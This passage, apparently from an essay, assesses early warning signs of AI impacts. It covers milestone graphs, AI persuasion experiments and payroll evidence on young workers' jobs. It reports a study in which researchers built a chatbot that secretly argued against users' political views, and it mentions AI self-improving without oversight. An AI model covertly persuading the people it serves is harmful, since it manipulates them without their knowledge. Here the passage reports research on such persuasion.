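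|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| *e* | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The best canary is therefore *a* for target 1 and *e* for target 2. If target 1 were the loss of most call-centre jobs and target 2 the loss of most driving jobs, a transport ministry that chose *a* would be watching a milestone unrelated to driving.

Bottlenecks depend on the target too. Every route to target 2 goes through *e*, so *e* is a bottleneck for it. Whether *a* is a bottleneck for target 1 depends on what the arrows mean. If *d* alone is enough to bring about target 1, *a* isn't a bottleneck, because *e* also leads to *d*. But if target 1 requires *b*, *c* and *d* together, it can't happen without *a*, since nothing else leads to *b* or *c*.

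The example also shows a weakness in counting arrows. If researchers discovered that *b* was two separate skills, *a* would have four arrows instead of three, even though nothing about AI had changed. Cremer and Whittlestone expect experts to split milestones and add connections as they learn more, and accept that this could change which milestones count as canaries. Counting also treats all arrows as equally important unless the experts weight them.

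They acknowledge other limits of their method. A large, varied group of experts is more likely to notice the important milestones but less likely to agree on one graph. Machine learning researchers may exaggerate the importance of their own areas, while experts from other fields may not know what current systems can do. The graph also becomes less certain as the target becomes more abstract, which is a good reason to prefer "AI replaces most medical typists" to "AI transforms medicine".

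The kinds of canary that Cremer and Whittlestone list are all advances in AI, such as learning from less data or summarising text well enough to be useful at work. But an impact on society also depends on decisions made outside AI research. Parliament and the justice ministry, for example, would help decide whether courts came to depend on AI judges. The closure of the last training college for judges would be a better sign that this change was becoming hard to reverse than any improvement in the software. Experts could add such events to the graph using the same method, but they would need to interview court administrators as well as computer scientists.

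### How much warning is enough

Etzioni thought that once a canary died, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni* calls this inconsistent, because the canaries are supposed to show that human-level AI is near. It argues that preparation might take many years and so should start before any canary dies, and it compares waiting to cutting the budget for disease control until a local epidemic has begun. Another reader adds that, long before human-level AI was close, people would need to know which lines of research lead to safe AI.

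The critic is right that a sign can't show an event to be imminent and also leave plenty of time, but how much time is enough depends on how long it takes to prepare for the particular change. Suppose a sign appears three years before AI can run convincing fake political campaigns and replace junior judges. An election commission that needs one year to write new rules has two years to spare, but a justice ministry that needs seven years to train a new generation of judges gets the warning four years too late.

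Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes a delay between a canary and what follows, and that the delay may sometimes be very short. Their graphs show what leads to what but not how long it takes, and they suggest that later studies add timescales.

Dafoe gives two reasons to expect some delays to be short. First, AI systems could barely play the Atari game Frostbite from 2013 to the middle of 2015. Someone extending that trend might have expected them to match people between 2050 and 2100, but they did so by the end of 2015. Second, Dafoe estimated in 2018 that training a system takes about one million to 100 million times as much computing power as running it. The computers that trained the first human-level AI might therefore be able to run ten million copies of it straight away.

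Earlier signs tend to be less reliable. In the made-up graph, suppose *e* happens in 2030, *f* in 2034 and target 2 in 2036. Watching *e* gives six years of warning instead of two, but in 2030 nobody knows whether *f* or *g* will follow. A government could watch both, making plans when *e* happens and spending money on them when *f* does.

### False alarms

Cremer and Whittlestone would rather have some false alarms than miss an important change, so they suggest a low bar for what counts as a canary. This makes sense if a false alarm only leads someone to read a few research papers unnecessarily. They also accept that a wrong map could waste resources and draw attention away from more important problems.

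A false alarm can do much more damage if people act on it, for example by deciding not to train as judges. The strength of evidence required should therefore depend on the response. In the example of the ten changes, the courts would still have a 69% chance of avoiding dependence after the sign appeared, so the sign would justify paying to keep a training college open but would be a very poor reason to close one.

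People also need a way to tell that an alarm was false. Chatbots have been able to hold substantive conversations on rich topics for years, so the last of Etzioni's warning signs has appeared. But the article gave no figure for how soon human-level AI should follow, so no date would show that the sign was a false alarm. A forecast such as "If this happens, there is a 40% chance of that within eight years" would be much more useful. One such forecast could easily miss, but someone who made fifty could check how often the events followed. Cremer and Whittlestone likewise say that people can find out how accurate their method is only by trying it and tracking its predictions.

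### Who chooses the target

The method starts once somebody has chosen a target event. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that it "does not provide guidance on how to identify and prioritise between events". This is a serious gap, because the choice determines who gets a warning. A government that asked only about target 1 in the made-up graph would rank *a* first. It might then stop following *e*, which would leave the people affected by target 2 without a warning.

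Cremer and Whittlestone give the public an important role. They argue that a small group of powerful people currently shapes AI's effects, and that citizens know far less about what is coming than the companies developing it. They recommend participatory technology assessments, in which members of the public help to evaluate a technology through methods such as citizens' juries, deliberative polls and scenario exercises. Non-experts often know more than developers about how a technology will work in their own lives, and a varied group may cancel out some of its members' mistakes. Cremer and Whittlestone cite Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as a success. They also distinguish real participation from consultations that organisers hold to win approval for decisions they have already made.

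In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, however, experts find the canaries before the public discusses them, so somebody has already decided which change to look for. They suggest that citizens might also help identify the initial areas of concern, and this seems to be where citizens could contribute most. It takes technical knowledge to say whether better memory would help AI plan, but not to say which losses would be hardest to live with. In Kisarawe, the villagers who depended on the swamp for water would probably have listed it as something to protect, while the company that destroyed it had much less reason to.

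The public's suggestions also have to be ranked. A sensible list would prioritize changes that are fairly likely, very harmful, hard to reverse, and possible to prevent or soften with some warning. A panel might still disagree about whether losing a craft is worse than losing a tax base.

Developers are making some of these choices themselves, as OpenAI's leaders did when they proposed limits on superintelligence. Companies have the best information about their models, so they need to be involved. But limits on how far AI exceeds human ability mainly address the fear that people will lose control of it. A town that depends on one call centre could lose most of its jobs to AI that never came near those limits.

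### When a warning speeds things up

Cremer and Whittlestone recognise that mapping the milestones on the way to more powerful AI might draw attention to the most promising research and so bring the target event closer. They recommend caution, but think the benefits of giving society time to debate and influence AI are likely to outweigh this risk.

Recent disclosures by AI companies show that this concern affects what the public sees. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Pachocki faced a similar choice over OpenAI's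 perplexity figures and published them, reasoning that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the help to competitors.

Redaction may sometimes be right, but it weakens the case for canaries as a tool of democracy, because people can't judge a warning for themselves if they see only the conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it helps to have more people look at evidence like that.

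The risk of publishing a warning sign depends on the change it is tied to. A detailed list of the abilities AI would still need to do its own research could help a rival company build a better model. The company would learn almost nothing about building one from a list of signs that hospitals can no longer manage without AI. Governments could therefore publish most of their warning signs for social impacts and be more careful with those for new abilities.

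### The case for general signs

Some people might reasonably prefer one good measure of overall AI progress to dozens of separate canaries. A single measure would take less work to follow, and it might give some warning of changes that nobody had named. It would also work well if the same advance made many changes more likely.

Dafoe thinks such a "common factor" is plausible, and suggests a good model of the world as an example. A machine that could read a physics textbook and connect it to what it knew about people, history and technology might combine many narrow abilities into something much more powerful. In that case, the ten changes in the earlier example would not be independent.

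Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of fast AI progress, in which each of the ten changes has a 42% chance, and an 80% chance of slow progress, in which each has a 2% chance. Each change still has a 10% chance overall. A general sign then appears that is four times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress:

| | Before the sign | After the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 20% | 50% |
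| Each of the ten changes | 10% | 22% |
| At least one of the ten | 35% | 59% |

The general sign more than doubles the chance of every change, so it is far more informative than the parking-fine sign was about the total. If AI progress works like this, ignoring general signs would be foolish.

There is some evidence that it does. Epoch AI found that its capability index began rising faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with a 40% acceleration, in October 2024, in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Both measures reflect abilities that many industries could use.

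But general measures don't always agree, so a government that wants a general sign still has to decide which one to trust. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed during that period, so anyone relying on it would have missed the acceleration. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss, although their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's figures. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast as before.

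It is also hard to predict a particular change from a general measure. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes how to extend the trend in its scores into what it calls a naive forecast of future capabilities. The result is another score, and a hospital would still have to work out what that score meant for its staff. OpenAI has linked its own measure to one specific result. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Mathematicians could use that figure to judge how soon other companies' models might do the same, if the companies measured loss in the same way. The figure wouldn't help an election commission predict when AI could change how people vote.

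Even in the favourable example, all ten changes have the same 22% chance after the sign, so a government that could prepare for only two of them wouldn't know which to choose. A general sign is still a good reason to hire more people who understand AI, practise making decisions quickly and check specific canaries every month instead of every year. But a justice ministry couldn't use it to decide whether to keep its training college open.

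Showing that a sign is general also requires naming some changes. In the made-up graph, *e* and *a* have the same number of arrows, but *e* is the better general sign because it has a route to both targets and *a* has a route to only one. The experts could find this out only because they had put both targets on the graph.

Kaplan evaluates pretraining loss as a warning sign of AI that improves itself without human oversight. Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, including skills that are useful for AI research, so it could stay flat while the danger grew. As a warning sign of AI-written propaganda, it has a different flaw, because it wouldn't change if a political party bought a million fake accounts and connected them to last year's model.

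## Warning signs for machine intelligence, elections and jobs

Researchers have proposed warning signs that machines will match human intelligence, that elections will be manipulated and that jobs will be lost. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested signs for the first two in 2020 and 2021, so we can compare their suggestions with what AI has done since. Economists separately found the sign for job losses in payroll records.

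### Twenty-five experts and a graph

Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts to try their three-step method on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Nine worked in machine learning and five in computer science with a specialism in AI. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one expert each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering.

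The interviewers asked experts what deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) would never be able to do, and which of its limitations other people seemed to overlook. They turned the limitations into a list of 34 milestones. Some are fairly concrete, such as answering open-ended questions about a picture, while others, such as common sense, are much vaguer. Cremer and Whittlestone kept the experts' own terms, so a few milestones may be different names for the same ability.

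Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph themselves rather than having the experts do it, gave the arrows no weights, and presented it as one of many possible versions. The trial therefore shows what the method produces but not whether a group of experts could agree on a graph, which is probably the hardest part.

Two milestones had the most outgoing arrows, so they became the candidate canaries in 2020:

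- **Symbol-like representations** are abstract, separate pieces of information that a system can recombine. For example, a system that had learned "red" and "cube" separately could recognise a red cube without having seen one. Cremer and Whittlestone expected this ability to support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory** is the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, reuse and update. They expected it to help AI learn continuously, draw analogies, and plan when rewards come long after the actions that earn them.

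Cremer and Whittlestone added a third candidate canary in 2021, the ability to recognise things that aren't visible in a scene, such as a number or someone's intentions. Like the earlier version, this one used interviews with 25 experts and a graph that the authors drew alone. The addition therefore probably reflects a change in how they read the graph, rather than anything new in AI.

### What the mathematics of 2026 can test

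One of the 34 milestones was mathematical reasoning, defined as the ability to develop, identify and search for proofs and to follow logical deductions. AI now solves major open problems in mathematics, so it has clearly reached this milestone.

We learn little from that success about symbol-like representations, the canary that was supposed to come before it. To test the graph's arrow from these representations to mathematics, someone would have had to measure the representations first and then see whether mathematics improved, but Cremer and Whittlestone gave no test for them. We could infer from the proofs that AI must have acquired them, but a canary gives no warning if people can detect it only through the event it is meant to predict. AI might also do mathematics without them, and even that wouldn't refute the graph, because an arrow means only that progress on one milestone makes progress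 on another more likely.

Memory is easier to test separately. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. This fits Cremer and Whittlestone's graph, since mathematics isn't among the abilities they expected flexible memory to make possible.

Their prediction about analogies looks weaker. They reasoned that an AI system comparing two things has to retrieve what it learned about them earlier. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, while the score for storing memories stayed at 0. This evidence is rough, because on-the-spot reasoning covers more than analogies and a model can compare things that are both in the text it is given. Still, it suggests that reasoning can improve a lot without better long-term memory.

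Cremer and Whittlestone also thought AI would need flexible memory to plan over long delays. But METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could often complete software tasks that take a person hours. AI can partly make up for poor memory by rereading files. Anyone who waited for flexible memory before preparing for AI that could do long tasks would have started too late.

These are judgments about how well people could check some of the predicted dependencies:

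| Earlier ability | Later ability | Can people measure the earlier one? | Can people measure the later one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-like representations | Mathematical reasoning | not without a new test | yes, by checking proofs |
| Symbol-like representations | Concept formation | not without a new test | only loosely |
| Flexible memory | Continual learning | yes, by testing recall weeks later | yes, by testing old skills after teaching new ones |
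| Flexible memory | Planning with delayed rewards | yes, by testing recall weeks later | yes, with long tasks |
| Concept formation | Positing unobservable things | only loosely | partly, with puzzles about hidden causes |

The two memory predictions are the most useful because researchers can measure both the improvement in memory and its predicted effect. They could give several models different memory systems, teach each model a new skill every month, and see whether the ones with better recall forget fewer old skills. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested research of this kind, including a study of whether better memory structures improve performance in irregular environments with slow feedback. At the other extreme, one expert's milestone was conscious perception, which has no accepted test.

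Success in mathematics also doesn't mean that HLMI is close. A model that is excellent at proofs but can't retain what it learned last week could still be unable to do an ordinary office job without help.

### An imagined warning about voters

For elections, Cremer and Whittlestone described how they would use the method but didn't carry it out. They would begin by asking people who run online influence campaigns what limited their campaigns. One plausible answer was that bots were poor at conversation. People stopped replying once they realised they were talking to a bot, which left little time to influence them.

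If limited language processing were the main obstacle to manipulation, improving it would make manipulation cheaper and more effective. Experts in language software, child development and evolutionary biology could then map the remaining milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone's example of a "canary", or early warning sign, was sentiment analysis, in which software identifies the feelings or attitudes expressed in a text. If sentiment analysis improved, regulators could monitor research on it or restrict access to it.

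The reasoning is sensible, but the warning sign has no threshold. Companies were already selling sentiment analysis when the 2021 paper came out, so a regulator would have needed to know how good it had to become before it counted as a warning. The outcome it is meant to warn of is also vague. "Voter manipulation" could mean one misled voter or a stolen election, and Cremer and Whittlestone noted that people disputed how much earlier attempts had achieved.

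### AI against champion debaters

Bots are no longer poor at conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

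| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters had several advantages. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

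AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied in under a second. The limits cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims tended to persuade more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

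This suggests that sentiment analysis is a poor canary. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points, but their sense of being understood fell by only about 7. Reading people's feelings may have helped the AI, but the quantity of information it gave seems to have mattered more. A regulator who watched only sentiment analysis could have missed the change that gave AI its advantage.

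The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by people had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

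### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic, but people using a chatbot at home can talk about whatever they like. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to normal use. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

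The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

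| | Eight weeks of secret persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The secret campaign was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned. To get even that many mentions, Velez and colleagues had to add an economics story and suggested topics for every group after five weeks. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it usually wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more of these messages but weren't any more persuaded.

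Participants exposed to the secret campaign were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder or more often would probably persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

The design favoured persuasion in some ways, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to use the chatbot often. It may also have limited persuasion, because participants knew they were in a study and the chatbot was only given new instructions, not trained to persuade. The researchers accept that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

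### From changed minds to changed elections

In both studies, one open conversation with AI shifted opinions substantially. They differ on how much this ability to persuade matters, because Hackenburg and colleagues arranged every conversation, while Velez and colleagues mostly waited for conversations to happen.

The effect of AI persuasion on a vote depends heavily on how many people it reaches. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of voters use a chatbot that secretly raises their support for one side by one percentage point. Overall support would rise by 0.3 points, enough to overturn a referendum lost by 49.8% to 50.2%. One open conversation that moved people by 21 points would have the same effect if it reached only about 1.4% of voters. But if most of the shift fades within months, a conversation in spring may have little effect on a vote in autumn, and an opposing campaign with the same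 AI could cancel it out.

Velez and colleagues treated support for basic income as a hypothetical ballot, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and donations. Neither study measured votes in a real election, so the results show that AI has become very persuasive but not that it has changed who governs.

An election commission would learn more by measuring how often political persuasion reaches voters. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. If that share rose tenfold before the next election, the commission would have good reason to look more closely. It could also ask popular chatbots the same questions every week and check whether the answers had begun to favour one side, since chatbots persuade people through text that an auditor could also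 read.

Even if AI changes the result of an election, voters can usually reverse it by choosing someone else next time. The result becomes hard to reverse if the winners weaken the courts or rig the next vote. Hackenburg and colleagues describe another possibility, in which rival campaigns all rely on the same few AI companies, and those companies gain power by deciding which positions their models can be used to promote. Either outcome would be a better target for a canary than "voter manipulation", because each is a specific change that people would be unable to undo.

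### Young workers as canaries

The best-known recent use of "canary" is about jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 16% in occupations exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. Their data came from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States.

The update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), also called *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, follows the same firms, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares young workers in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three.

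From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left employment in the more exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The headline figure was 13% in the original version of August 2025, 16% that November and 19% a year after the original. These figures don't form a trend, because the first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm, while the third is a simple comparison. By the same simple comparison, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

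Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

These findings fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners, but the researchers don't claim to have shown that it is. The most and least exposed occupations had already been diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Education also explains much of the gap. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after the researchers allowed for how many people in each occupation had been to college. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, the difference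 was 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

Adjusting for education may remove some of AI's real effect. If AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, it will affect graduates' jobs most, and the adjustment will hide part of the damage. The data can't show which explanation is right.

### Evidence against an AI effect

If AI caused the fall in junior jobs, firms that adopted it should have cut those jobs the most. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and journalists.

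They found the same decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could also rule out average effects larger than 2% on users' earnings and hours. But work had changed a good deal, since many people had new tasks, such as checking what AI wrote.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, but the records stop in December 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI. The comparison between workplaces is also less clear because about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even where employers did nothing to support it. A firm might also stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to replace them.

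Other results are mixed:

- In the United States, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.
- In Norway, Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps*, found that private-sector employment had grown by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026, which is hardly any difference.
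- The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study by Tucker that found less hiring of young Americans in exposed industries straight after ChatGPT's release, although some of the trends may have started earlier.

The American findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes a care worker is missing from the payroll figures for programmers but doesn't count as unemployed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses. Young workers are also less than a tenth of the workforce in the study, so even a large gap among them barely affects the total.

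The newest figures complicate the picture further. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the payroll results every month on a public dashboard. In October 2026, it gave these annual growth rates for workers aged 22 to 25:

| | Most exposed fifth, since ChatGPT | Least exposed fifth, since ChatGPT | Most exposed fifth, past year | Least exposed fifth, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −4.5% | +1.3% | −5.4% | −3.6% |
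| Men | −2.5% | +2.7% | −3.1% | +1.1% |

Jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI are disappearing faster than before. But for young women, jobs in the least exposed occupations have started to disappear too, so the difference between the two groups was only 1.8 percentage points over the past year, compared with 5.8 points a year over the whole period. This suggests that some of the recent weakness has another cause, because AI is unlikely to explain losses in the jobs it affects least. The least exposed fifth has only about 6% of employment in the sample, though, so the pattern may not last.

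### Is the fall in junior hiring reversible?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat young workers as canaries because AI might affect them before it affects employment more widely. So far, the same payroll data show no widespread job losses. Korinek and colleagues point out that the muted effects on the labour market to date are consistent both with AI's effects staying small and with the economy being at the very beginning of something extreme.

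A hiring freeze by itself is easy to reverse, because a firm can advertise for juniors the next month. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) leaves open whether the patterns it reports will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse". American firms have been hiring and dismissing fewer people in general, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. If that is the main cause of the gap, young people's prospects should improve when hiring picks up.

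The change would be harder to reverse if it stopped people from becoming experts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish knowledge that can be written down from knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. AI seems to compete mainly with the first kind, which is most of what beginners have to offer. But beginners gain the second kind by working, so a profession that stops hiring them will eventually run out of experts.

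Here is a made-up profession of 30,000 people, in which 1,000 join each year and stay for 30 years:

| Change in hiring | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | 28,000 people | 24,000 people |
| Stops completely | 20,000 people, all with at least 10 years' experience | nobody |

If hiring falls by a fifth, the profession shrinks but can still train as many beginners as needed. Even if hiring stops, plenty of people who can teach the work remain after ten years. The change becomes practically irreversible only when nobody is left to learn from and neither AI nor written records can fill the gap. A 19% shortfall among young workers is therefore a very early sign of this danger, and a government would have years to check whether it was real.

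Individual workers have much less time. Someone who graduated in 2024 and never got a first job in accounting may not benefit if hiring resumes in 2034, because firms may prefer that year's graduates. By Pols and Romijn's standard, the change could be irreversible for that person even if it is reversible for the profession. To find out, researchers would have to track the people who missed out as well as the number of jobs.

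Three observations would help distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. If hiring recovers across the economy but not for juniors in occupations exposed to AI, general economic weakness is a poor explanation for the fall in junior hiring. If firms that stopped hiring juniors later struggle to find experienced staff and start training people again, the change is reversing. If universities and employers close their training programmes, the change is becoming harder to undo, whatever caused it.

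### Which sign was most useful?

| Target | Proposed sign | Can people measure the target? | Lead time | Link to irreversible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | flexible memory and symbol-like representations | partly, with tests of many abilities | not stated | none until people use the AI |
| Manipulated elections | better language processing, such as sentiment analysis | yes, if someone specifies a number of votes | not stated | only if the winners or AI suppliers entrench their power |
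| Loss of jobs | fewer young workers in exposed occupations | yes, with monthly payroll data | unknown for wider job losses, probably decades for the loss of a profession's skills | plausible, through the loss of training |

The warning sign for jobs is the most useful of the three. Anyone can follow its number each month and check it against a comparison group, and what it measures could plausibly lead to a change that people couldn't easily undo. But nobody has said how large the gap between the two groups must become, or how soon wider job losses should follow, for the warning to count as right or wrong.

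The election sign correctly predicted what AI would become able to do, but AI's ability to persuade was a poor guide to how often it would have the chance to persuade anyone. The signs for machine intelligence were the hardest to use, because people still can't measure one of them directly, and AI became able to do long tasks without the other appearing first.
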